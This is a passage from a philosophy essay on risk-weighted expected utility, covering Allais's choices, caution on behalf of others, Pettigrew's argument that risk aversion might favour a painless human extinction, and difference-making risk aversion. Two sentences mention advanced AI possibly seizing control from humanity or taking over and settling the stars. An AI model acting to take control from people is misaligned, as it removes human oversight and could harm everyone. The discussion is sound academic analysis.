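To value a gamble in Buchak's way, we put its outcomes in order from worst to best. We start with the value of the worst outcome, since we are sure to get at least that much. Then we add each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. The weight is a risk function, r, applied to the probability of getting at least that much. For three outcomes with values u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, the risk-weighted expected utility is

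REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂),

where p₂ is the chance of getting at least u₂, and p₃ is the chance of getting u₃. Each further outcome adds another term of the same kind. The risk function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A cautious person has a risk function that curves below that line, such as r(p) = p².

Suppose a rescue is equally likely to save 10, 20 or 60 people. Its expected value is 30 lives. With r(p) = p², it is worth 10 + (2/3)² × 10 + (1/3)² × 40, or about 18.9 lives.

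This risk function values a gamble at the average result we would get if we played it twice and kept the worse outcome. Sheila has a one-in-four chance of finding 100 species at the second reserve on both of two independent visits, so she would value it at 25 species. She could be much less cautious than this and still choose the first reserve, as long as r(½) is below 0.49.

If extinction is worth 0 and the present Earth 1, someone who squares the probability of winning values a 51% chance of a prize at about 0.26 times the prize's value. They would refuse Cowen's bet, and would accept a bet at the same odds only if the prize were at least 3.8 times as good as the present world.

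In a passage that Mogensen discusses, Buchak suggests that someone can reasonably care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. That ratio implies r(½) = 1/6, which fits the curve r(p) = p^2.585. The table shows how good the prize must be, compared with the present world, to justify staking the world on it.

| Chance of winning | Risk-neutral | r(p) = p² | Near Buchak's limit |
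|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | about 148,000 |
| 51% | 1.96 | 3.84 | 5.70 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.10 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Even someone at the edge of reasonable caution would risk the Earth for a 51% chance of six Earths. If value is unbounded, some prize is good enough to justify the risk, however small the chance of winning. This makes the theory reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. It does give the original St Petersburg game a finite value, which is only $1.50 for someone who squares probabilities. But if the prize quadruples with each toss instead of doubling, the game again has infinite value for her. She would also accept a 51% chance of quadrupling the number of Earths, and would keep accepting that bet, round after round, until she lost everything.

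### Allais's choices

Someone with diminishing returns to value could make all the choices in the p² column. If she maximises the expected square root of value, she needs exactly the same prizes. To show that caution can be something other than diminishing returns, Buchak needs a case where the two come apart. The French economist Maurice Allais described one in 1953. An organiser draws one of 100 tickets, and there are four gambles:

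| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, but C to D. These preferences conflict with expected utility theory, however much people value each sum of money. A and B differ only if the organiser draws one of the last 11 tickets, and C and D differ in the same way. Under the sure-thing principle, which is part of expected utility theory, we should ignore the tickets on which two options give the same result, so anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C.

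Buchak's theory allows the common choices. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of her winnings in millions, and r(p) = p². She values B at 1 and A at about 0.992, so she takes the sure million. She values C at about 0.022 and D at about 0.012, so she takes the chance at $5 million. Choosing A over B would introduce a 1% chance of getting nothing, while choosing C over D only raises that chance from 89% to 90%. On Buchak's theory, the effect of a one-point change in probability can depend on the rest of the gamble.

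A defender of expected utility can try to explain the choices by regret, an idea that Mogensen traces to the statistician Howard Raiffa. Someone who ends up with nothing may be worse off for having turned down a certain million. That is plausible for a gambler but gives an altruist less reason to be cautious, because people who miss out on a vaccine don't get any sicker if the donor passed up a safer programme.

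The popularity of these choices is also only weak evidence that they are rational. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* describes an experiment by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which most people preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. When the experimenters described the same options in terms of deaths, most people preferred the gamble.

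### Changing one's mind

A person who makes Allais's choices can also disagree with her own future decisions. Suppose she has picked B, and before she commits, the organiser offers to tell her whether the ticket is among the first 89. If it isn't, she can keep the sure million or swap it for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. With the utilities above, the swap is worth about 1.85 and the million is worth 1, so she will swap. But planning to swap turns B into A, which she ranks below B before she hears the news. She would therefore pay up to $15,000 of her million to avoid hearing it. Someone who maximises expected utility would never pay to avoid free information like this.

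She could solve the problem by making a plan and sticking to it, even when she would rather do something else. But Zhao argues that an altruist who makes such plans should almost always act as if she were risk-neutral.

In Zhao's example, 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has an even chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody. The other is certain to save 400. Someone who squares probabilities values the risky response at 250 lives, so she chooses the safe one. But suppose health agencies will face 100 outbreaks like this, with independent outcomes. A policy of always taking the risk has a 97.2% chance of saving more people than the safe policy. She values the risky policy at about 47,200 lives and the safe one at 40,000. She would prefer the risky policy for any series of eight or more outbreaks.

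Buchak's theory allows the decision-maker to refuse the single bet and accept the series, which many people find natural, although Samuelson argued against it. But she runs into a problem if she has to decide one outbreak at a time. At the last outbreak, the earlier results are settled, so she faces a single bet and chooses the safe response. She can foresee this at the second-last outbreak, so she chooses the safe response there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. She ends up saving 40,000 people, even though she would rather have accepted the whole series of bets and could have done so.

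Zhao concludes that she should choose the best long-term plan and follow it, which means taking the option with the higher expected value each time. He makes a parallel argument about groups. If each agency decides separately, they may all play safe, even though each would prefer that they all took the risk. Zhao notes that the philosopher Johanna Thoma made a similar argument in 2019 about cautious people who decide step by step. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma cites that work as one reason to doubt that Buchak's theory can account for choices like Allais's.

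A cautious person could object that it is odd for a plan she made decades ago to bind her last decision. Zhao replies that ignoring the plan would mean treating her earlier self as a stranger. But he accepts that his argument doesn't apply to someone who adopts a plan with few decisions left. It also fails if a single coin settles all 100 outbreaks, or if one decision has much higher stakes than all the others together. Staking civilisation is the clearest case of such a decision. So Zhao gives altruists a good reason to take independent risks with grants and treatments, but no reason to take Cowen's bet.

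Uncertainty about the rest of the world can have the same effect on a single decision as a long series of bets. If everything else is certain, someone who squares probabilities needs about a 71% chance of winning to play double or nothing, even when only a thousandth of the world's value is at stake. Squaring probabilities is equivalent to imagining that we play twice and keep the worse result. When the rest of the world is very uncertain, luck elsewhere nearly always determines which result is worse, so a small independent gamble adds roughly its expected value. Tarsney's theorem about background uncertainty applies too, because someone whose risk function always rises never prefers a stochastically dominated option. Buchak's theory therefore makes little difference to small altruistic gambles.

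### Caution with other people's welfare

Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that altruists should reject risk aversion even in a single decision. He distinguishes choices about one's own welfare from choices about other people's, and thinks we should maximise expected welfare when a gamble affects others. In simple cases, this means a donor should give only to the charity with the highest expected benefit instead of spreading her money to reduce risk.

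Zhao's outbreak shows why this might be right. Suppose nobody knows which 400 patients the safe response would save. Each patient then has a 40% chance of survival under the safe response and a 50% chance under the risky one. Every patient who wants to live should prefer the risky response, however cautious she is, because she will either live or die and the risky response makes living more likely. An official who chooses the safe response guarantees 400 survivors but lowers every patient's chance of being one of them. But this reasoning counts against Cowen's bet, which worsens the prospects of everyone alive today.

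Thoma describes a patient who can have a treatment that will certainly shorten her life by two years, or another with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18. The average loss from the second is 1.8 years, but a patient who squares the probability of the better outcome would treat her 90% chance of losing nothing as 81%, and so count the loss as about 3.4 years. If either choice is rational, a doctor who decides for her needs to know whose attitude to risk to use.

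Buchak thinks that if the doctor knows the patient's attitude, she should defer to it. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to be more careful with other people than they would be with themselves. Thoma suggests that neither intuition nor practice settles the matter. She cites a meta-analysis which found that what people choose for others is only weakly related to what they predict those others would choose.

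### Buchak's cautious default

Often we don't know how much risk someone would accept. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak imagines an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice will slightly relieve a pulled muscle but do nothing for a spasm. Someone could reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks we should give the acquaintance ice, and that we would deserve criticism for using heat even if it worked and even if he would have chosen it.

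She concludes that when we don't know a person's attitude to risk, we should choose as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. She thinks decisions that mainly affect people in the distant future should therefore be very cautious, since we know nothing about their attitudes to risk. She has applied this to climate policy.

Pettigrew agrees that caution should count for more, but thinks Buchak goes too far. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. If the leader falls, everyone will be badly hurt, and she can't consult the others before deciding whether to go on. All eight agree on how good reaching the summit would be, how bad an injury would be and how likely each is, but three would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, although the majority would go on.

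Buchak's default would forbid us to impose a risk on a stranger even if only one person in a million would refuse it. Pettigrew finds this far too strict. He also points out that a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think them too dangerous. Buchak replies that learning that most people would accept a risk can't justify imposing it if a sizeable minority would refuse. Pettigrew agrees about a sizeable minority, but not about a tiny one.

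Under his softer principle, we combine the attitudes of everyone we might harm, giving extra weight to the cautious. One way to do this is to take a weighted average of their risk functions. Suppose the three reluctant climbers square probabilities, the other five are risk-neutral, and the leader counts each reluctant climber twice. An even chance of success then gets a weight of about 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the reluctant climbers and 0.5 for the others. The extra caution applies only when someone might be harmed. Pettigrew sees nothing wrong with choosing, even on behalf of a cautious companion, a holiday that may be merely good or wonderful over one that is sure to be very good.

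Both principles face a puzzle that Buchak takes up in the abstract for her *Jack Smart Lecture*, given at the Australian National University on 30 July 2026. The puzzle is why it is wrong to expose someone to a risk without consent, but permissible to deny them the chance of an equally large benefit. She concedes that the cautious default "lacks justification" as it stands, and looks for one in the ethics of distribution. If we should give priority to people who are worse off, perhaps we should also give priority to the worse outcomes one person might face. Buchak (2026), describing a conference talk from earlier that month, applies this connection to choices between charities and between policies, whether or not we know the attitudes of the people affected.

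In 2017 Buchak argued in the other direction, using the cautious default to work out what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. She concluded that they would give priority to the worse off. She now says the two views support each other. That should reassure people who already accept one of them, but it gives a utilitarian who rejects both no new reason to accept either.

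### When our choice changes who will exist

Mogensen argues that respect for other people's attitudes to risk gives no workable rule for the long-run future. He starts with a fixed population and two ways of respecting everyone's attitude. We could combine their risk functions into one and apply it to total welfare, as Pettigrew does. Or we could work out how good each gamble is for each person, using that person's own risk function, and combine the results. Mogensen tests these methods by dividing Allais's gambles between two people, whom we can call Ann and Bob:

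| Option | Tickets 1–89 (Ann, Bob) | Tickets 90–99 (Ann, Bob) | Ticket 100 (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | $1 million, $0 | $5 million, $1 million | $0, $1 million |
| F | $1 million, $0 | $1 million, $5 million | $1 million, $0 |

Ann gets gamble A under option E and gamble B under option F. Bob gets D under E and C under F. If they have the usual preferences, both prefer F. But the two options give the same amounts of money on every ticket and differ only in who gets which amount. If Ann and Bob benefit equally from money, total welfare is the same either way, so Pettigrew's method allows us to choose E even though both prefer F.

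Pettigrew had already answered a similar objection by arguing that, when people differ in their attitudes to risk, anyone who aims at the greatest total welfare will sometimes have to overrule a unanimous preference. Mogensen accepts this, but denies that overruling both Ann and Bob could count as respecting them. Pettigrew later replied that we must justify to people the risk function we use, not each choice we make with it. Mogensen finds this unconvincing because E and F tie on every risk function, so pointing to the one Ann and Bob share doesn't explain why we ignored what they wanted.

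If that is right, respect requires us to start with each person's own prospects. This method fails when our choice affects who will exist if, as Mogensen holds, people who never exist have no level of welfare. He finds the idea that they have one as hard to believe as the idea that logic has a temperature.

We might instead look at each population that could exist, work out its members' prospects on the assumption that it does, and then apply the risk function again to the results. Mogensen shows that this can penalise us for adding a happy person. In his example, three states are equally likely and everyone squares probabilities:

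| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Ann 4, Carl 0 | Ann 10, Bob 0, Carl 0 | Ann 0, Bob 10 |
| H | Ann 4, Carl 0 | Ann 10, Bob 0, Carl 0 | Ann 0, Bob 10, Carl 1 |

Option H differs from option G only in that Carl also exists in state 3, with a life worth living. Under G, each state has a different population, so we use the totals of 4, 10 and 10, which gives 4 + (2/3)² × 6 ≈ 6.67. Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so we have to treat them as a single gamble for its members. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Carl has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. These add up to 5.25, which gives 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 ≈ 4.56. Adding a good life for Carl lowers the result because it changes how we have to group the states.

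We could also consider only the people who are certain to exist. Mogensen finds this reasonable, but it makes respect for attitudes to risk largely irrelevant to the distant future, because hardly anyone who might live then is certain to exist. This restriction still counts against Cowen's bet, as person-affecting views do, but for reasons unrelated to people's attitudes to risk.

McCarthy and colleagues' method avoids Mogensen's problem, but if a good life ranks above nonexistence, it favours playing Cowen's bet however cautious people are.

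An altruist can still apply a risk function to the total value of the world, since that total is well defined however many people exist. But if Mogensen is right, she has to defend her caution as a reasonable attitude of her own towards how much good there will be, not as deference to the people her choice might create. Sheila would defend her choice of nature reserve in the same way.

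## Does risk aversion favour preventing extinction?

An altruist who is risk-averse about how much good there will be seems to have an obvious reason to prioritise preventing human extinction. Greaves and MacAskill take roughly this view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which argues that the effects of our choices on the far future matter most. The projects they recommend mostly reduce the risk of catastrophe, and they think risk aversion generally strengthens the case for reducing risks.

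Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* reports a similar result. The research group used Buchak's formula to compare charities in a world where hens and shrimp might be suffering immensely and a catastrophe might destroy the value of the future. Projects to prevent such a catastrophe were at least five times as cost-effective as the next-best option if their benefits lasted 10,000 years or more. But the model included no futures worse than extinction.

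Including such futures can reverse the ranking. Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a 70% chance of a utopia worth 100 and a 30% chance of a dystopia worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. Survival has an expected value of 40. Someone who squares the probability of the better outcome values survival at −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so she prefers extinction. If the dystopia were worth 0 or more, she would not prefer extinction however risk-averse she was.

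### Pettigrew's four futures

Pettigrew applies this reasoning to a donor with a large sum to give away. His unit of value is one year of human life filled with extraordinary pleasure, and he considers four ways the future might go:

| Future | What happens | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10 billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
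| Mediocre | Humanity lasts as long but with little happiness on average, or is happier for a shorter time | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Early extinction | Humanity dies out within a century, after mediocre lives | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable | 10 billion people at a time suffer almost constantly for a billion years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

The donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that works to prevent extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end for humanity. Either donation would change the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. (Pettigrew's text has "one in ten thousand", but his formulas and his estimate of the benefit use the smaller figure.) The other three futures gain or lose probability in proportion to how likely they already are. Giving to the Happy Future Fund therefore also makes the miserable future more likely, by about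 one in a trillion.

A risk-neutral donor should fund survival, because that adds about a billion units of expected value. Now suppose the donor uses the risk function r(p) = p^1.5. The happy future is the best outcome, so its weight is its probability raised to the power 1.5. That reduces it from 10^(−5) to 10^(−7.5), or about 1 in 32 million. The miserable future is the worst outcome, so it gets whatever weight is left after we transform the chance of avoiding it:

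1 − (1 − 10^(−7))^1.5 ≈ 1.5 × 10^(−7).

That is about 1 in 6.7 million. The two futures are equally far from zero, but misery now has almost five times as much weight as happiness. This donor values the whole future at about −10^12, so she would prefer certain extinction to leaving things as they are. The next table shows what she thinks the Happy Future Fund would achieve, in millions of units:

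| Future | Change in expected value | Change in risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Mediocre | +1 | +1.5 |
| Early extinction | about 0 | about 0 |
| Long miserable | −10 | −15.2 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 |

The Quiet End Foundation has almost exactly the opposite effect, so she ranks it first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last.

If the risk function is p^k, the ranking flips once a donor is cautious enough that k exceeds about 1.41. The Happy Future Fund adds weight to the happy future in proportion to 10^(−5k), and to the miserable future in proportion to 10^(−7). These are equal when k = 1.4, and the small benefit from the mediocre future raises the threshold slightly. A donor at this threshold values an even chance of saving 100 lives the same as saving 38 for certain. This is mild caution compared with Buchak's suggested limit, at which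 the same gamble is worth about 17 lives.

Pettigrew presents this as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice to donors. He thinks the conclusion must be wrong but can't identify the mistake. He says it may lie in the theory of value or in the assumption that only outcomes matter morally.

### How fragile is the result?

Pettigrew finds that the probability of early extinction does not affect the ranking for exponents of 1.5 or more. The probability of the miserable future matters much more. In the table below, only that probability changes, apart from an equal and opposite change in the probability of the mediocre future.

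| Chance of the long miserable future | Exponent above which the painless end ranks first | Value such a donor puts on an even chance of saving 100 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | just above 1 | 50 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.20 | 44 |
| 1 in 10 million (Pettigrew's figure) | 1.41 | 38 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.94 | 26 |
| 1 in 1 billion | none within Buchak's limit | – |

Making the miserable future ten times as bad has the same effect as making it ten times as likely, and nobody has good evidence about how bad or how likely it is. A billion years of torment for nearly everyone may be far less likely than Pettigrew assumes, since hardly anyone would want it. But he points out that farm animals' lives have become much worse over the past few centuries while their numbers have grown enormously, so progress for those in charge can leave others worse off.

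The result also depends on the mediocre future being almost worthless. If it lasts a billion years, Pettigrew's figure makes an average year of life in it worth a hundred-millionth of a wonderful year. He uses the same rate for early extinction, so the lives of 10 billion people over the next century are together worth as much as 100 people living wonderfully for that century. If we give the mediocre future a value of 10^13, still only a millionth of the happy future's value, the Happy Future Fund ranks first for every donor within Buchak's limit. Pettigrew could reply that many people in this future are miserable, so their suffering might nearly cancel out everyone else's happiness, but the two would have to balance very precisely.

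Others may reject Pettigrew's assumption that only human pleasure and pain count. Including animals or digital minds does little to strengthen the case for preventing extinction, because they could suffer in the miserable future as well as flourish in the happy one. Counting art, science and philosophy as goods might do more, since a happy future would be full of them and a miserable future has no equivalent evil. With Pettigrew's other numbers, these goods would have to make the happy future about three times as valuable to reverse the ranking at an exponent of 1.5, and about nine times as valuable at 1.6.

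Pettigrew rejects the view that it is good in itself for intelligent beings to exist, even if they are miserable. He thinks we value humanity for what it can do, such as loving and creating, and people in the miserable future never get to do those things. Similarly, he interprets the common desire for humanity to continue as a desire for it to continue in a way that is good on the whole.

### Whose caution should count?

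So far, the argument applies only to risk-averse donors. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the principle that risk-averse people's attitudes should count for more when we choose for others. Most people seem to be fairly risk-averse, and he expects that to continue. If he is right, even a risk-neutral donor may have to fund painless extinction.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) argue that this extension is poorly motivated. If someone's attitude to risk is only a personal judgement about how to pursue her goals, we can't infer from it what is good for her, and we have little reason to adopt it unless we are her legal proxy or elected representative. If it reflects her interests, adopting it leads to conflicts with impartiality like the one Mogensen found by dividing Allais's gambles between two people.

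They also explain more simply why Pettigrew's lead climber should turn back. She shouldn't expose the others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explanation fits other cases better than giving extra weight to cautious people does. A surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without knowing how cautious the patient is. And we may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without asking about his attitude to risk.

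Pettigrew's reply to Mogensen, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), had already given a reason to consult other people's attitudes. It compared choosing a risk function with choosing a probability. Two people with the same evidence might reasonably disagree about the chance that share prices will rise. Utilitarianism doesn't tell someone acting for both of them which figure to use, so Pettigrew thinks that person needs a figure they can justify to both. This is a reason to take everyone's attitude into account, but not to give cautious people extra weight.

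Even if we should consult the people we affect, our choices partly determine who they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. If she has one in her twenties, when her life is turbulent, the child is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and will grow up to be cautious. If she waits until her thirties, when her life is stable, she will have a different child, who is certain to be merely satisfied but will grow up to love risk. Whichever she chooses, her child's attitude to risk will favour the other option, since the cautious child would prefer the safe choice and the bold child the gamble.

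If we instead judge each option by the attitudes of the people it would create, we can end up choosing one that leaves them worse off whether things go well or badly. Suppose another parent is deciding whether to raise a child in the suburbs or the city. The child is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy in either place, but life in the suburbs is slightly more pleasant. A child raised in the suburbs will grow up cautious, and one raised in the city will grow up to love risk. The child who loves risk would value the gamble more highly, so on this view the parent should choose the city.

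Pettigrew argues that when we don't know who will exist, we should be cautious if every population that might exist would be cautious on the whole. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition holds, and think the same puzzles would return if some populations were more cautious than others. Their objections don't affect Pettigrew's argument about donors who are cautious themselves.

### Reducing misery without extinction

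A cautious donor who accepts every number in Pettigrew's model has better options than supporting a painless end for humanity. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly on whatever might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. The Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one part in 100,000, and it does so by making every kind of survival less likely. A project that achieved the same reduction by making the mediocre or happy future more likely would stochastically dominate the foundation's work, so it would be better whatever the donor's attitude to risk.

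At an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund would rank above the Quiet End Foundation if a donation to it also reduced the probability of the miserable future by about one part in 85,000. That is much smaller than the one part in 1,000 by which the same donation already reduces the probability of extinction.

Pettigrew replies that the Quiet End Foundation could also spend part of its money on improving the future in case humanity survives. He considers a version in which both charities double the chance of the happy future and make the miserable one several times less likely. At an exponent of 1.5, even a small reduction in the chance of the miserable future makes the Happy Future Fund the better choice. At 1.7, it takes about a fivefold reduction, and at 2 even a ninefold reduction isn't enough. So if both charities improve the future equally, a very cautious donor may still prefer the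 one that hastens extinction. But this is no argument against giving all the money to a project that only makes the miserable future less likely.

A painless end may not be possible anyway. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh cite the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who admits his plan would need everyone to comply and nobody to get pregnant by accident. They think the realistic ways to hasten extinction are things like burning fossil fuels as fast as possible, building weapons for a future war between great powers or rushing towards dangerous AI. Each could leave survivors in a much worse world. Advanced AI, for instance, might take control from humanity without killing everyone. Trying to end humanity could therefore raise the chance of the outcome the cautious donor most fears.

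They also show that Buchak's theory can undermine a good reason to wait. Suppose our planet and a neighbouring one will share the same fate, with a 70% chance of utopia and a 30% chance of dystopia. Someone who squares probabilities would rather have no civilisation on either planet. Humanity can go extinct now, or it can wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting us prevent civilisation on the other planet, and then go extinct. Going extinct now leaves the other planet's future to chance, which she values at −2. Waiting gives a 15% chance of dystopia there, a 50% chance of no civilisation and a 35% chance of utopia, which she values at −15.5. She therefore prefers to go extinct now, even though waiting might let her prevent a gamble that she thinks nobody should take.

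This happens because the chance of no civilisation reduces the weight on utopia (from 0.49 to about 0.12) more than the weight on dystopia (from 0.51 to about 0.28). Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to reject the theory. But the result does show that wanting to avoid great risks differs from wanting to avoid great suffering, since someone who wanted to prevent suffering would have a reason to wait.

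*The Case for Strong Longtermism* gives an example of work whose value doesn't depend on survival being better than extinction. An AI far more capable than humans might take over and settle the stars in pursuit of its own goals, with a huge workforce of AIs whose welfare could matter morally. Civilisation would then last a long time whether or not humans controlled it, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that making it better would be worthwhile even if we expected the future to be bad overall. For a cautious altruist, however, the value of preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone depends on whether she thinks the future that follows is a gamble worth taking.

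## Is it benevolent to want to be sure of making a difference oneself?

Some donors turn down extinction work because they expect their money to achieve nothing, which is a separate concern from how good the future will be. This is difference-making risk aversion, the attitude of the donor in the earlier drought example who chose the clinic because he was sure to save 100 people whatever the weather.

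Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence. They define a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers one option to another exactly when it is better for the world. Their paper, later published in *Philosophical Studies* (2024), starts with two donors who have $1,000 each.

Mustafa is choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which hands out bed nets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks that AMF does slightly more good on average, but that each charity has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If he gives everything to AMF, he has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. If he splits the money, and the charities succeed or fail independently, that chance falls to 25%.

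Evie accepts that work to prevent extinction does the most expected good. But the chance that her $1,000 would make the difference is perhaps one in a trillion trillion, so she gives to global health instead.

Greaves and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence about how common these choices are, but they say that many people who make them cite risk aversion as a reason.

### Why caution about the world doesn't explain these choices

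Suppose other donors have given $100 million to AMF and $10 million to SCI, and a dollar does equal good at either charity if its programme works. If Mustafa wanted to make the combined result less risky, he would give his whole $1,000 to SCI, because donors have already given so much more to AMF's bed nets. His gift is too small to close that gap, so he would have no reason to split it. If he considered the value of the whole world, so much else would be uncertain that his choice would barely affect the risk. He should then give everything to the charity with the higher expected value.

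Evie's gift to global health doesn't make the world's future any safer either. If work to prevent extinction would have made no difference, humanity would either have survived without her help or died out despite it. Someone who cares about the total has no reason to regret the first case. Like Pettigrew's cautious donor, she might still oppose extinction work because she fears a miserable future, but not because her gift would probably achieve nothing.

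Wanting to make a big difference doesn't cause the conflict by itself. The expected difference an action makes is

expected value of the world if we act − expected value of the world if we do nothing.

The second term is the same for every option, so maximising the expected difference leads to the same choices as maximising expected value. But wanting to make a difference can still lead to ugly wishes. Greaves and colleagues imagine Jon, who is about to help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe so that he can save more people. But he has no control over how bad it is, and he should go and help in either case. Wanting to make a difference changes people's choices only when they are also averse to risk in that difference.

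### Swap and sweeten

In an example called "Swap and sweeten", a fair coin decides how well the world will go without the donor's help. She can do nothing or choose one of three projects, where x is some positive bonus:

| Option | Value of the world (heads / tails) | Difference the donor makes (heads / tails) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| A | 20 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| B | 10 / 20 + x | 0 / 20 + x |
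| C | 10 / 20 | 0 / 20 |

Projects A and C both give the world an even chance of 10 or 20. They differ only in which side of the coin gives which result, and a benevolent person has no reason to care about that. Project B is C plus a bonus on tails, so it stochastically dominates A.

But A is sure to add 10, while B has a 50% chance of adding nothing. Suppose the donor values her contribution at its square root. She prefers A when

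√10 > ½ × √(20 + x).

Squaring both sides and multiplying by four gives 40 > 20 + x, so she prefers A whenever x is below 20. (A footnote in the 2022 version of the paper mistakenly gives 2.5.) With a bonus of 19, she prefers an even chance of 10 or 20 for the world to an even chance of 10 or 39. Buchak's formula gives the same cut-off for someone who squares probabilities.

The donor makes this mistake because she treats heads as a failure for project B. But if the coin lands heads, the world does well without her, and B helps only when things would otherwise be at their worst.

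### Two donors who both play safe

The other main objection involves two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Greaves gave a version in which the safe project saves two lives and the risky one saves five or none, depending on a coin flip. The same coin flip decides both risky projects, but in opposite ways, so if both donors take the risk, exactly one will succeed.

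| Total lives saved | Renzo plays safe | Renzo takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rio plays safe | 4 | 2 or 7 |
| Rio takes the risk | 2 or 7 | 5 |

If each donor values his own contribution at its square root, the safe project is worth about 1.41 to him and the risky one about 1.12. Both choose the safe project and save four people, although they would have been certain to save five if both had taken the risk. If they instead cared about the square root of the total number saved, and nothing else affected that total, each would take the risk whatever the other did.

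Benevolent people can also fail to coordinate. Two friends who would both rather meet for curry may end up having pizza because each expects the other to be at the pizza place, but a phone call would solve their problem. When people share the same beliefs and want to maximise the same expected value, the best joint plan is always stable, because no one could raise that value by departing from the plan alone. By contrast, Rio and Renzo would have no stable agreement to take the risk however long they talked, since each would rather switch to the safe project.

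Greaves and colleagues discuss a weakness in this objection. In their example, one person is averse to risk in the total number of lives saved and another is risk-neutral about it. Each does what seems best to her, and together they save 49 or 149 people when they could have saved 50 or 150. So ordinary risk aversion can also make a group do worse for certain. Greaves and colleagues reply that this pair does worse because their attitudes to risk differ, whereas Rio and Renzo do worse because of an attitude they share. They admit that this argument is not conclusive. The dominance argument is stronger, since it needs only one donor and makes no assumptions about how benevolent people should cooperate.

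Ambiguity aversion, a preference for gambles with known probabilities, can cause a similar failure. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball from each. Two donors each choose an urn to bet on, one backing red and the other black. A winning bet saves 10 lives on the known urn and 11 on the unknown urn. If each donor fears that her colour could make up as little as 40% of the unknown urn, and uses that figure, she expects to save 4.4 lives by betting on the unknown urn and 5 by betting on the known one. Both therefore choose the known urn, and together they save 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, they would have been sure to save 11, because one of them would win whichever colour was drawn.

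### Knowing one's own effect

The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck of Rethink Priorities offered several defences of difference-making risk aversion in 2024. One is that we usually know much more about what our own actions add than about how good the world will be overall. A donor can estimate what bed nets do, for example, but not the world's total value. Avoiding projects that might achieve nothing could then be a useful rule of thumb, much as looking after one's own family can be a sensible way to promote everyone's welfare.

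Clatterbuck accepts that the rule sometimes leads to dominated choices, but points out that in "Swap and sweeten", project B dominates A only if, without the donor's help, the world would be better on heads than on tails by at least 10 and at most 10 + x. If the world would be equally good either way without that help, someone who was risk-averse about the world could reasonably choose A too.

But aid for emergencies can easily fit the pattern. In the drought example, the clinic leaves 1,100 survivors in a dry year and 1,300 in a wet one. If drought relief saved 300 people in a dry year instead of 200, it would leave 1,300 survivors in that year and 1,200 in a wet one. Relief would then dominate the clinic, but a donor who values his contribution at its square root would still fund the clinic.

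Our ignorance of the world's total doesn't do much to justify a donor's caution either. By Tarsney's theorem, when the background is uncertain enough and independent of a small gamble, the option with the higher expected value tends to dominate. Greater uncertainty about the rest of the world therefore makes it harder for Mustafa to justify splitting his money. Evie's position is easier to defend, because the theorem gives little support to gambling on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

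A reader of Clatterbuck's argument suggested rejecting stochastic dominance because it can push people towards fanatical bets. The donor could accept only a weaker principle, which favours an option if it is at least as good however the coin lands and better on at least one side. Difference-making risk aversion is compatible with that principle, but the donor then has to prefer project A to project C even though both give the world the same chance of each outcome.

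### The value of having made a difference

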